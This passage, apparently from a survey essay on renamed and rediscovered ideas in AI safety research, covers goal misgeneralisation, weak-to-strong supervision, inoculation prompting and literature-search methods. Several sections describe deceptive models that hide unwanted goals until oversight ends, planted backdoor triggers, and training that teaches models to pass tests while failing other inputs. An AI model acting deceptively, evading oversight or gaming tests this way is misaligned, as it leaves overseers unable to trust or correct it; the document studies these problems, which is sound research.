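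Chan's team added the requirement that an explanation be complete. Researchers have to specify which differences between inputs matter, and the test randomises everything else. This suits safety researchers, who may worry less about whether a described mechanism exists than about whether something outside the description also affects the output. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that some academics who work on causal methods have a related requirement, that a mechanistic explanation cover the whole path from input to output. Most work in the field would not meet that requirement, including the well-known account of attention heads that continue repeated patterns.

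The separation did not last long. By 2024 Geiger and colleagues had shown how to express mediation analysis, activation patching, causal scrubbing and steering in terms of causal abstraction, and that year Geiger and Chan both helped organise a workshop on mechanistic interpretability. *AxBench*, a 2025 paper by Wu, Geiger and colleagues, cites Vig, Geiger and Chan together as part of a single approach to understanding networks. A student from any of these communities who follows those references will find all three methods.

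## Learning the wrong goal and learning from weak supervisors

A system that does well in training may have learned something other than what its makers intended. A program that brakes whenever the human driver in a recording does might be responding to pedestrians, or to some other sign that usually accompanies braking. Mainstream researchers had studied this problem under several names before safety researchers wrote about goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. The overlap is large, so it is a fair test of the defenders' claim that a concern for safety leads researchers to run different experiments.

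### Causal confusion, shortcuts and underspecification

In imitation learning, a program learns to copy an expert's actions from recordings. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A program trained on images that include the dashboard can predict most of the driver's braking from the light, so it may never learn to respond to pedestrians. When the program drives the car itself, the light comes on only after it brakes, so the light is no help in deciding when to start braking. A program trained on images without the dashboard would drive better, even though it would have less information.

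To test this, the team used two simple control tasks and three Atari games. For each, they trained two networks of the same design on the same demonstrations. One could also see the expert's previous action, which in Pong appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Experts often repeat an action, so this was a useful clue to the next one. On recordings they had not trained on, all the networks predicted the expert's moves with almost no errors, and in Pong the network with the clue did better. But when the networks played for themselves, those with the clue either needed many more demonstrations to catch up or never did.

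De Haan and colleagues cite a more realistic study by another team that had a similar result. Giving a driving program a record of the car's recent path improved its predictions of the recorded driving, but the car then travelled about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions on average.

As a remedy, de Haan's team trained a network that could play with any selection of its inputs hidden, tested it with different selections, and kept the inputs that led to high scores. With 30 inputs there are about a billion selections, so they estimated a separate weight for each input instead of trying every selection. On the two control tasks, the team found the right inputs after tens of attempts. The method worked less well when they mixed the inputs, which is one practical reason to want the disentangled representations that Locatello's group studied.

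Image classifiers can also succeed for the wrong reason. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures of the same kind, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned their positions. Shape, position and the number of white pixels all gave the right answer in training, so the data didn't show that shape was the intended rule.

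Geirhos and colleagues called such rules shortcuts and listed older terms for related problems, including "dataset bias" and "covariate shift". They also pointed out that these networks do generalise, but not "in the intended direction", which is close to the idea of goal misgeneralisation.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that networks trained on the same data often fail in different ways, which would be unexpected if the data simply favoured the wrong rule. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seeds. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary photographs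 gave little indication of its score on pixelated ones. The training data were compatible with several rules, and the seed helped determine which one each copy learned.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Safety researchers demonstrated goal misgeneralisation with an existing game, CoinRun, which Karl Cobbe and colleagues had designed to test whether agents can cope with new levels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the original version, in which the player starts at the far left and has to reach a coin at the far right without hitting an obstacle. Only collecting the coin earns a reward. The levels vary widely but the coin is always at the end, so an agent that pursues the coin earns the same reward as one that just goes right.

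Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. It played 100,000 different levels for a total of 200 million steps. The team then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged enemies and reached the right-hand end, but it generally ignored the coin.

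The agent often collected the coin anyway, because the coin was in its path. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places, and it collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude program that kept moving right and jumped at random collected it in 55.50%, so the agent's result is weak evidence of even partial success. The researchers attributed most or all of the remaining 3.63 points to the trained agent's skill at avoiding obstacles. In one level, the agent jumped endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

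Langosco's team also tested whether the agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had always been. When they made the wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. The training method also uses a second network, called a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest near the wall and about the same whether or not a coin was present. So the two networks had learned different substitutes for the coin, even though they were trained together.

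The problem was easy to fix once the team knew about it. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent run past it much less often.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, reproduced the failure with a different training algorithm and ten random seeds. As a control, they made the coin invisible during the test. The agent's average reward hardly changed, so it had been finding the coin by accident. In their version, training with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins elsewhere.

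These results confirm each other to some extent, because the second experiment could have failed. But the two teams did not reach the idea independently. Shah had advised Langosco's team and proposed the term "goal misgeneralisation", which replaced their earlier name, "objective robustness failure".

### Skill and goal measured separately

In the experiment with stars and moons, a network that follows position and a network that guesses both score at chance on the altered pictures, so their scores alone do not distinguish competent use of the wrong rule from incompetence. Langosco and colleagues separately counted how often the agent died or got stuck, a failure of skill, and how often it reached the end of an altered level without the coin, a failure of goal.

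This matters for safety because a skilled agent with the wrong goal can do more harm than a clumsy one. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know, and had learned to follow an expert partner that visited them correctly. The team then replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following its partner and did far worse than if it had moved at random, even though it could observe its own negative rewards. When the team instead turned the agent's view upside down, the agent only got stuck near the top of the map.

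Langosco and colleagues also tried to define the difference mathematically. Let τ be the path that an agent takes. They call a case goal misgeneralisation if the test reward is low and, on average,

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

The left-hand side is the probability of the path averaged over many possible agents, each heading for some goal. The right-hand side is its probability averaged over "devices", which respond to their immediate surroundings according to a fixed rule. The researchers compared the two averages on paths in a small grid. A path that led efficiently to the goal's former location was roughly eight million times as probable under the first average as under the second. The second average was higher for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route. The researchers constructed these paths themselves, and they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical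 in larger environments. For CoinRun, they had to infer the goal from the agent's behaviour.

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization more broadly, without requiring reinforcement learning or any representation of a goal inside the system. The system must behave as though it were pursuing some other goal, and it must be capable of the intended task, meaning that a better prompt or a little more training would make it do the task well. In one of their examples, they prompted Gopher, a large language model, with ten dialogues that required asking for the values of two unknown quantities before working out a sum. When they gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, its output was "What's 6?"

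This definition makes the idea less distinctive. Shah and colleagues apply it to image classifiers that detect snow instead of wolves, or the hospital where an X-ray was taken instead of pneumonia. Geirhos and colleagues had already used the pneumonia case as an example of a shortcut. Langosco's team claimed the first demonstration of goal misgeneralisation, but the wolf experiment, published in 2016, counts as an earlier one under Shah's definition.

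Even so, the safety motive evidently led to different experiments. Langosco and colleagues trace the concern to forum discussions from 2016 onwards, and two of their tests came from forum posts. In one, suggested in 2019, an agent needs keys to open chests but gets a reward only for opening them. The team trained the agent where keys were scarce. When they tested it where keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for. Someone who only wanted a higher benchmark score would have had less reason to build a test in which the agent competently does something pointless.

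Langosco's team cited both the shortcut paper and the underspecification paper, so they did not present the general problem as new. They did not cite de Haan, whose work was in some ways closer because it also dealt with agents that act. They may have missed a useful comparison, since de Haan's remedy is to find the right inputs by trying alternatives, whereas theirs depends on somebody noticing that the coin never moves. Causal confusion can also affect the goal itself. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study in which programs learned a reward function from people's preferences between pairs of robot movements. The programs learned the wrong reward in all three tasks, even with many comparisons.

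The older line of research has continued with its own terminology. *GABRIL* (2025) builds on the methods that followed de Haan's, using records of where people look while they act to keep imitators from relying on irrelevant parts of a scene. Safety researchers have also borrowed from mainstream work. Armstrong's team adapted a technique that trains a model to find several different explanations for the same data. From 50 altered CoinRun levels, without any rewards, their program produced two hypotheses about what the reward was for. After a person chose between them by looking at two pictures, the retrained agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. This is a clear improvement, but the company that reported it owns the algorithm, which makes the result hard for others to check.

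### Strong students and weak teachers

If AI systems become more capable than people, human supervisors will sometimes misjudge their work. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied a version of this problem using existing models. A small language model stood in for the human supervisor, and a larger one stood in for the more capable system.

The procedure has three steps. Researchers first train the small model, the teacher, on correct answers to part of a dataset. They then use the teacher's answers to other questions, including its mistakes, to train the large model. Finally, they train a fresh copy of the large model on the correct answers to find out how well it could have done, which gives a ceiling. The main measure is the performance gap recovered:

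PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

For example, if the teacher gets 70% of test questions right, the student 80% and the ceiling is 90%, then PGR = 10 / 20 = 0.5. A value of zero means that the student is no better than its teacher, and a value of one means that the teacher's mistakes did no harm. PGR doesn't show the size of the gap, since a teacher at 88%, a student at 89% and a ceiling of 90% also give 0.5.

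On a range of language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half of the gap when a model of roughly GPT-2's ability supervised it. A change to the training objective raised this to nearly 80%. Results were weaker for predicting which of a chatbot's answers people would prefer, a task much closer to the supervision safety researchers have in mind.

Machine learning researchers had long known that a model can outperform the labels it learns from. The simplest reason is that random mistakes tend to cancel out. If an annotator mislabels one in five pictures of cats, a network that learns from thousands of these pictures will usually still label cats correctly. In self-training, a model labels new examples and learns from its own most confident answers. In co-training, which Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell introduced in 1998, two models learn from different information about the same examples and provide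 labels for each other. For instance, one model might learn from the words on a web page and the other from the words in links to it.

Burns's team knew this literature and cited work on noisy labels and on "weak supervision", an established name for training on cheap labels that are often wrong. Their improved objective closely resembles a 2014 method by Scott Reed and colleagues, which they also cited. The student is trained to match a mixture of the teacher's answer and its own current answer. Suppose the teacher labels a statement false and the student labels it true. If the teacher's answer has a weight of 0.4 and the student's has a weight of 0.6, the target is a 60% probability that the statement is true. This lets the student keep a correct answer when the teacher's label is wrong, but it also reinforces the student's own mistakes.

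Burns's team therefore knew they were mostly reusing an existing method, but their comparison was new. Researchers in older studies generally used weak labels because good ones were expensive, and they wanted the best possible classifier. Burns's team deliberately made the teacher less capable than the student and measured how much of its existing ability the student kept. They also discussed where their analogy fails. A future model trained on huge amounts of human writing may be much better at imitating human mistakes than GPT-4 was at imitating those of a small model, which would make the experimental results too optimistic.

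### How older theory explains the effect

The cancelling out of random mistakes cannot fully explain these results, because a small model tends to get the same kinds of question wrong. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), Hunter Lang and colleagues explained the results by extending ideas from the theory of co-training and self-training. The central idea is expansion, which means roughly that any group of mislabelled examples has enough correctly labelled neighbours.

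As a simplified example, suppose that the teacher mislabels 20 of 100 examples, that the student always gives the same answer to neighbouring examples, and that every group of mislabelled examples has at least twice as many correctly labelled neighbours. If the student gets everything right, it disagrees with the teacher 20 times. If it copies five of the mistakes, it must also give wrong answers to at least ten correctly labelled neighbours. It then disagrees with the teacher on those neighbours and on the 15 mistakes it didn't copy, which makes at least 25 disagreements. The student therefore matches its teacher most closely by correcting all the mistakes.

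In general, let α be the share of examples that the teacher mislabels, u the share on which the student copies a mistake, and c the smallest ratio of correctly labelled neighbours to copied mistakes. Then

disagreement ≥ α + (c − 1)u

Copying mistakes always increases disagreement if c is greater than 1, but can reduce it if c is less than 1. Lang and colleagues do not assume that the student always treats neighbours identically, and they also cover examples that the teacher leaves unlabelled.

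The condition is most likely to fail in the cases where safety researchers most want it to hold. If human reviewers overlook every instance of a certain kind of security flaw, the mislabelled programs will mostly have mislabelled neighbours, and a student could copy the mistake while still giving similar programs mostly the same label. A high average PGR on ordinary questions does not rule this out.

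Later theory supports a similarly cautious view. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower limits on the student's errors, and concludes that the teacher must generalise well and be well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often it is right. It also warns against training the student for too long, because the student may then copy the teacher's mistakes.

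The same 2025 paper takes an earlier result about how much the student can gain and proves a similar one for predictions that are probabilities. The earlier result assumes that the true function is among those the student can learn, and that the set of those functions has a suitable shape. The student's average squared error is then at most the teacher's error minus the average squared difference between their predictions. If the teacher's error is 0.25 and the difference is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.15. Such a result would be useful in practice because people can measure how far two models disagree without knowing the right answers, but nobody can be sure that the assumptions hold for a question that people can't answer themselves.

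### Two papers on inoculation prompting

In October 2025, two groups of safety researchers published a method for stopping a language model from learning an unwanted behaviour from its training data, and both called it inoculation prompting. During training, the researchers instruct the model to show the unwanted behaviour, and they leave that instruction out when people use the model.

Daniel Tan and colleagues, in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), tested this on a model trained to write insecure code. Such training can make a model malicious in conversations unrelated to programming. When the training examples came with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the model no longer showed this wider malice under ordinary conditions. A likely explanation is that the instruction already accounts for the bad behaviour, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general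 behaviour.

Nevan Wichers and colleagues tried the method in four settings. In one, they trained a model on programs that pass the supplied tests but fail on other inputs, and added a request for that kind of program. The model learned less of the unwanted behaviour without losing much of the intended ability. The two papers' results agree in direction.

Neither paper is strong evidence that the other group had the right idea, because one group may have taken the idea from the other. Two teams with no contact would be unlikely to choose the same unusual name, so at least one probably knew of the other's work before publication. The experiments are more useful as confirmation because they used different tasks and could have given different results.

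The basic operation is also older than either paper. In 2019 Nitish Keskar and colleagues trained a language model on texts labelled with codes for their source or style, so that users could choose a style by supplying its code. In 2023 Tomasz Korbak and colleagues put one marker before desirable text and another before undesirable text during training, then supplied only the desirable marker when using the model. This is called conditional training, because the model learns what text to expect given a label. Inoculation prompting uses an ordinary sentence as the label for bad examples and needs no label when the model is used after training. It also relies more on what the model has already learned about the sentence's meaning.

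Conditional training should leave the model able to produce the undesirable text when given the matching label. *Inoculation Prompting* reports the same problem. The instruction "You are evil" readily brought back the malicious behaviour, and "You write insecure code" and even "You write secure code" also did so, at least to some degree. Telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless did not bring it back. A company that tested such a model only under ordinary conditions might think it had removed the behaviour, even though a harmless remark about programming could bring it back.

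### Deception and trojans

Casper likened deceptive models to networks with trojans, or hidden triggers, and thought the main difference was their origin. An attacker usually creates a trojan by tampering with the training data, whereas a deceptive model would arise because training produced the wrong goal. He did not consider this example a major blind spot, because many safety researchers already understood the connection and were doing excellent work on trojans.

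The comparison works well for one kind of deceptive model. Shah and colleagues imagine a system that has an unwanted goal and knows its developers may shut it down if it acts badly. In training it would behave exactly like a system with the intended goal, and it might act on its real goal only when it had reason to think nobody would notice. Some sign that oversight had ended would then serve as the trigger, and researchers could look for it with methods designed for trojans.

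One reader of Casper's post thought the comparison was a big stretch. The reader wrote that methods for detecting trojans would be enough if deception only meant behaving very differently in response to certain cues. But whether a model is deceptive depends partly on the reasoning behind its answer, and a deceptive answer need not look unusual. For example, a model might recommend a medicine because it is the best one, or because the model has learned to favour the manufacturer and is hiding this. If the medicine is the best, the recommendation could be identical in both cases, and no search for inputs that cause strange outputs would reveal the difference.

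The objection is sound and limits the comparison, but the comparison is still useful. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately planted behaviours in models and found that safety training often failed to remove them. Researchers who plant a behaviour know what they are looking for, so they can check whether a proposed detector finds it. They would not have that knowledge to check against if a model had become deceptive without anyone intending it.

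## How to search other literatures

A search for the exact words "goal misgeneralisation" will not find the 2019 paper on causal confusion in imitation learning, which came out before the term existed. The searcher would need the older name, and someone who already knew it would have little need to search. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, studied a similar problem in medicine. In 1986 he introduced the term "undiscovered public knowledge" for conclusions that follow from published papers but that nobody has drawn because nobody has read those papers together.

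### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

Swanson's first example concerned Raynaud's disease, in which small blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow too much in the cold. According to *EpiphaNet*, a paper on a later search program, he began with articles on the disease and found a few reports that patients had unusually thick blood and stiff red blood cells. He then searched for articles on those blood properties, leaving out any with Raynaud's in the title. Some showed that dietary fish oil made blood thinner and red cells more flexible. Swanson concluded that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, which no one had suggested in print.

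Swanson's argument used 25 articles about fish oil and 34 about Raynaud's disease. Swanson (1987), in *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected*, reported virtually no references between the two groups. In 1988 doctors in Albany described a controlled trial with 32 patients and concluded that fish oil may improve patients' tolerance of cold. One small trial is not much evidence, but Swanson had also predicted that a lack of magnesium might contribute to migraine. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, wrote that more than 12 groups had since published findings that supported this prediction, but did not count any groups that had looked and found nothing.

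Swanson wanted to combine two facts that nobody had combined, while a researcher worried about rediscovery wants to know whether somebody has already had the same idea. Both have to find papers that may use different terms from the ones they know and share no references with them.

Swanson and Smalheiser wrote a program that takes the titles of articles on two topics and lists the words that occur in both sets, leaving out about 5,000 words that are too common to be useful. A person then reads the titles containing the shared words and decides whether there is a real connection. The method depends on the two literatures sharing some vocabulary, such as "viscosity". It is often reasonable to expect this of renamed ideas too, since two groups with different names for a method may still use the same words for its inputs or purpose.

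It is much harder to start from one topic and have a program find the other. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* ranked topics by how many connections they shared with Raynaud's disease, and fish oil came 1,025th. A more elaborate measure ranked it 1,512th. *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* used articles from before 1986 and trained a program to discard unhelpful connections. In the best version, fish oil moved up to 45th, high enough that a patient person reading down the list might reach it.

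Davies (1990) pointed out in *Generating New Knowledge by Retrieving Information* that some inferences that seem new will already have been suggested in an article that the database did not cover or the search did not retrieve.

### Following references and searching by meaning

Researchers can also search without guessing the right words. In 2014 Claes Wohlin published guidelines for using one such method, snowballing, in reviews of software engineering research. The searcher starts with a few relevant papers, then checks the papers they cite and the papers that cite them. The searcher repeats this with each new relevant paper until a round turns up no more.

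Snowballing works only where references connect the papers. Someone starting from the Raynaud's articles would probably never have reached the fish oil ones. The choice of starting papers also matters within AI. Elhage and colleagues' 2022 paper on superposition discusses disentanglement, so a reader could get from it to the older literature in one step. A reader could not do that from the January 2025 version of Paulo and Belrose's paper on random seeds. It is safer to begin with at least one paper from each community that might have had the idea.

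Newer search programs turn the question and each paper into vectors and return the papers whose vectors are closest to the question's, so a paper can match without containing the question's words. In 2024 Anirudh Ajith and colleagues tested this with LitSearch, a set of 597 questions about papers in machine learning and natural language processing. The share of the right papers that appeared in the first five results was 24.8 percentage points higher for the best program of this kind than for a standard keyword method. The programs have improved since. However, the questions came from researchers in the same fields as the papers, so the results are only weak evidence of how well such programs find an idea that another field knows by another name.

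### The Erdős problems

Mathematics offers a more demanding test, because one can often establish that an old paper answers a particular question. Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems in scattered publications. Thomas Bloom has collected them on a website, which listed 685 of 1,105 as open on 31 October 2025. A problem may be listed as open only because the people who maintain the list don't know of a solution. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), write that mathematicians had wasted a fair amount of effort on problems that somebody had already solved.

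With GPT-5's help, they found published solutions to ten problems that the site had not marked as solved, and noteworthy partial progress on ten others. The ten solved problems were about 1.4% of those then listed as open. That share is a minimum, because they may have missed other published solutions.

When OpenAI researchers announced these results in October 2025, they wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions", which could also mean that it had solved the problems itself. They later admitted the mistake and deleted most of the posts. The Decoder criticised the announcement but considered the search itself useful, particularly where the literature is scattered or uses inconsistent terminology. The mathematician Terence Tao thinks such searches are the most immediate use of AI in mathematics.

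Google DeepMind later tried its research agent Aletheia, which writes, checks and revises proofs, on 700 of the open problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that the developers counted 13 as addressed. Five had apparently new solutions, and the other eight had already been solved in print. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, credits Aletheia with four solutions of its own rather than five. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the developers thought many of the problems had stayed on the list because the literature was obscure, not because the problems were hard.

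Aletheia failed on most of the list, and the problems it could solve were probably also the ones that human mathematicians were most likely to have solved already. Its results therefore don't show that eight in every 13 results by such systems are repetitions.

*From Solvers to Research* gives a broader count, covering work on Erdős problems by several AI systems. In about 85 cases, a system produced a result without significant human help and nobody knew of comparable work beforehand. People later found comparable earlier work for about 25 of them. That number can only rise as people find more old papers, though "comparable" work is not always the same result. Some of the 25 results may also not have been independent, since a model could have learned the argument from the older paper during training.

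Earlier solutions aren't always in journals. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, but Liu notes that one of these problems, number 397, had appeared in a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. A thorough search of research papers could have missed it. Careful checks can also miss answers that are in the literature. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of research problems, used AI agents to check each problem's status, but still had to remove a question about group theory when a second review found a published answer.

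### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, which had attempted about 4,000 problems. The next day it withdrew three of them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026) because a sign error in one also undermined the other two. OpenAI revised another 14, mostly to repair proofs and clarify statements. One revision replaced an obsolete citation, but none of the announced changes concerned an earlier proof of a manuscript's result.

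This is only weak evidence that the results are new. Mathematicians had barely begun to read the manuscripts, and those looking for errors might not notice a precedent. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results come with a formal proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Such a proof can show that a theorem is correct, but not whether someone had already proved it. Specialists in each area will probably need years to check the whole collection for precedents.

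Other work by OpenAI's models has drawn more specific complaints. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that in August 2026 some mathematicians objected to how the company had handled credit for ten earlier results. *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations* examines a manuscript on a class of functions used to study how densely spheres can be packed. The manuscript presents its use of the Mellin transform, a standard tool, as its first innovation, but an uncited 2016 paper had already used the transform prominently for the same purpose. The critic was sure that the model had learned this from the 2016 paper. That may well be right, but similarity alone does not prove it, since two people working on the same functions could both think of a standard tool.

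### When AI suggests the idea

Language models also propose research projects, and some of their proposals repeat published work. In 2025 Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi asked 13 experts to compare 50 AI-written research proposals and papers with the existing literature. The experts judged that 24% of them paraphrased an earlier method step by step or borrowed heavily from it, and the earlier authors confirmed these cases. In an earlier study, more than 100 natural language processing researchers rated AI-written ideas as fairly novel. Both findings can be true because an idea can seem novel to an expert who hasn't searched for its predecessor.

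The proposals also tend to resemble each other. In *Alien Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) extracted 2,457 recurring ideas from papers on language models. They showed the whole list to Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro 300 times each, in a different order every time, and asked for a new and feasible combination of three ideas. Both models repeatedly chose ideas from a small part of the list. The researchers did not compare the models with people in the field choosing from the same list, who might also have had favourites.

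Giving the model some information about the researcher helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) describes a pilot study in which Claude Haiku suggested one project to each of 24 AI researchers based on their biography and publication titles. Two pairs of researchers received nearly the same suggestion, and all four suggestions were about measuring uncertainty in medical image analysis. The other 20 suggestions were distinct, but even this modest repetition could add up if thousands of people consult the same few models.

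Language models are more useful for finding earlier papers than for confirming that none exist, because a researcher can open and check a paper but has nothing to check when a model's answer is that an idea is new. In seconds, a model can translate a German article or suggest a search term from signal processing.

### A search procedure

These results suggest a way to search for an idea that may have another name. Steering vectors are a convenient example because we already know some of what the search should find, although knowing this makes the search look easier than it would have been in early 2023.

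The researcher should start by describing the idea's inputs, operation and purpose without using its name. For steering vectors, the inputs are a network's internal representations of two sets of examples that differ in one respect. The operation is to subtract one set's average representation from the other's and add the difference to the representation of another input. The purpose is to change one property of the output without retraining the network. Nobody could have found the predecessors of Turner's method by searching for its original name, "algebraic value editing", but this description closely fits several of them.

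The next step is to list other fields that would need such an operation, and the words that people there would use for it:

| Field | Why people there would want it | Possible search terms |
|---|---|---|
| Word meaning | to complete analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to ..." | word vectors, analogy, vector offset |
| Image generation | to change one attribute of a picture | latent space arithmetic, attribute vector |
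| Text generation | to control tone or topic | controllable generation, style transfer |
| Adapting trained networks | to add or remove a skill cheaply | weight averaging, model editing |

A language model can help extend the table. Its first suggestions will often be the ones everybody gets, so it is worth asking more than one model, and asking each for fields that seem unlikely.

The researcher then searches with each field's own terms and picks the paper that best fits the description. The first three rows lead towards word2vec, White's smile vector and Subramani's work on sentences, all of which came before Turner's method. Next, the researcher checks the papers that the best match cites and the papers that cite it. The older papers may describe known weaknesses, such as the smile vector's tendency to change a face's apparent gender. The newer ones may contain a stronger version of the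 method, which would be a better baseline.

The next step is to send the description to a specialist in the most promising field and ask what they would call the idea and what simple method it would have to beat. These questions are better than "is this new?", which is hard to answer and invites a polite reply. Such help can be quick. A reader of Turner's post needed only about an hour to lay out the relevant literature, but he did so after the team had finished the work.

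Finally, the team should write down the date, the databases and search terms they used, the people they consulted, and the closest matches, with a sentence on how each differs from their idea. Readers can then see, for example, that the team searched for "style transfer" but not "model editing", and suggest what is missing. The record also helps the team show later that they reached the idea independently, since it documents what they had and had not read by that date.

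### How long to spend

A search is worth the time if it costs less than it can be expected to save. The average saving in days is

p × q × s × D

where p is the probability that relevant earlier work exists, q is the probability that the search finds it if it does, s is the share of the project that it would save, and D is the length of the project in days. Suppose that p is 0.2, q is 0.7, and the earlier work would save half of a 60-day project. The average saving is 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 60 = 4.2 days, so a search that takes one or two days is a good investment and one that takes a week is not.

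A researcher should stop searching when more searching would take longer than the time it is expected to save. If finding the earlier work would save six days, one day of searching with a 0.5 probability of finding it saves three days on average. If three more days would raise the probability to 0.7, they would save only another 1.2 days in total, so the researcher should stop after the first day. It may be quicker to run a three-day experiment than to search for earlier work.

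The weakest part of the calculation is p. Nobody has measured it for AI safety research, and the rate of three in ten from the Erdős problems comes from a very different kind of work. But the conclusion does not depend much on the exact figure, because even if p is only 0.05, the full search saves an average of about one day. The formula also leaves out benefits such as finding an old warning, like the one about badly designed probes, which can be worth more than the days saved.

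An unsuccessful search does not prove that an idea is new. In the example, the probability that earlier work exists falls from 0.2 to

0.2 × 0.3 / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) = 0.07

So a team that has searched reasonably well can write that it found no earlier work, but if it writes "We are the first," it claims somewhat more than it knows.

### Reading first or thinking first

The advice that Casper criticised, to start a project before reading much of the literature, has some merit. Beginners who have never trained a probe may not understand why an old paper on probes matters, and a person can read for months without learning how to do research. Reading may also make everyone approach a problem in the same way, and a research community can benefit from a variety of approaches, at least when the problem is hard.

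Conjecture, an AI safety company, ran a programme called Refine from August to October 2022. Its organiser wanted to produce researchers with radically different agendas of their own, rather than more people to work on established ones. The five participants spent two weeks studying the history and philosophy of science and how people come to know things about alignment, then ten weeks proposing ideas, getting feedback and writing.

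By that standard the organiser scored the programme "0/5". In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, published in November 2022, he reported that two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from existing approaches. One was still developing an agenda, one had moved towards building up the field, and one felt they needed more training. Together the participants had written about 25 forum posts, and all said they would highly recommend the programme. The organiser still planned no further cohort, partly because he thought his own research was a better use of his time.

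He blamed the result partly on recruitment, because he had advertised on websites and chat servers connected with effective altruism and the rationalist community, where he was unlikely to reach a linguist or a sociologist. A commenter thought his verdict too harsh, since even a well-run programme would rarely produce a completely new direction. Both points seem fair. The programme had no comparison group and only five participants, most of whom had already thought a good deal about alignment before they arrived, so it can't show whether people have more original ideas if they read less. It does suggest that encouraging people to be different is not enough if they all come from the same background.

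The organiser had set out to produce unorthodox ideas, but he concluded that participants needed to know the existing ones sooner. In his list of improvements, he wrote that they should have begun by looking for holes in existing models of alignment and by taking a "sweeping tour of the state of the art".

A researcher can think through an idea independently and still search the literature before starting the bulk of the work. Writing down the idea, the reasons for believing it and the experiment that would test it takes an afternoon. If earlier authors approached the problem differently, these notes preserve whatever was original in the first version. Small experiments can also come before the search, since they are quick and often help the researcher describe the idea more precisely. When a project will occupy several people for months, postponing the search until they write up the results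 is hard to justify.

### When earlier work turns up late

Even a team that searches carefully will discover some earlier work only after publication. The team should first work out what its paper has in common with the earlier one, because a shared question needs a much smaller correction than a shared method or result. If the method is the same, the most useful response is often to run the older version on the new data. This gives other people a comparison they can use, and it is what Hendrycks wanted from Turner's team.

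The team should also correct the paper itself, not only acknowledge the precedent in a reply to a comment. A sentence such as "after publication we learned that Subramani and colleagues had used the same term for a related method" gives credit without implying that the team knew all along. The team should remove or narrow any claims to be first. If it thinks it may have heard the idea in a talk and forgotten, it should mention that too, since readers might otherwise count the two papers as independent evidence.

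Keeping the earlier version available lets readers see what changed and when. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI promised to publish corrections to its manuscripts as new versions and leave the old ones public. This is better practice than deleting posts, as OpenAI's researchers had done a year earlier. People who have already built on the paper may not check for a new version, so it is worth writing to those who would be most affected and to the earlier author.

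If the newer name has already caught on, it may be too late to replace it. The team can still put the older term in the abstract and keywords, so that a student who knows only one name will find both papers.
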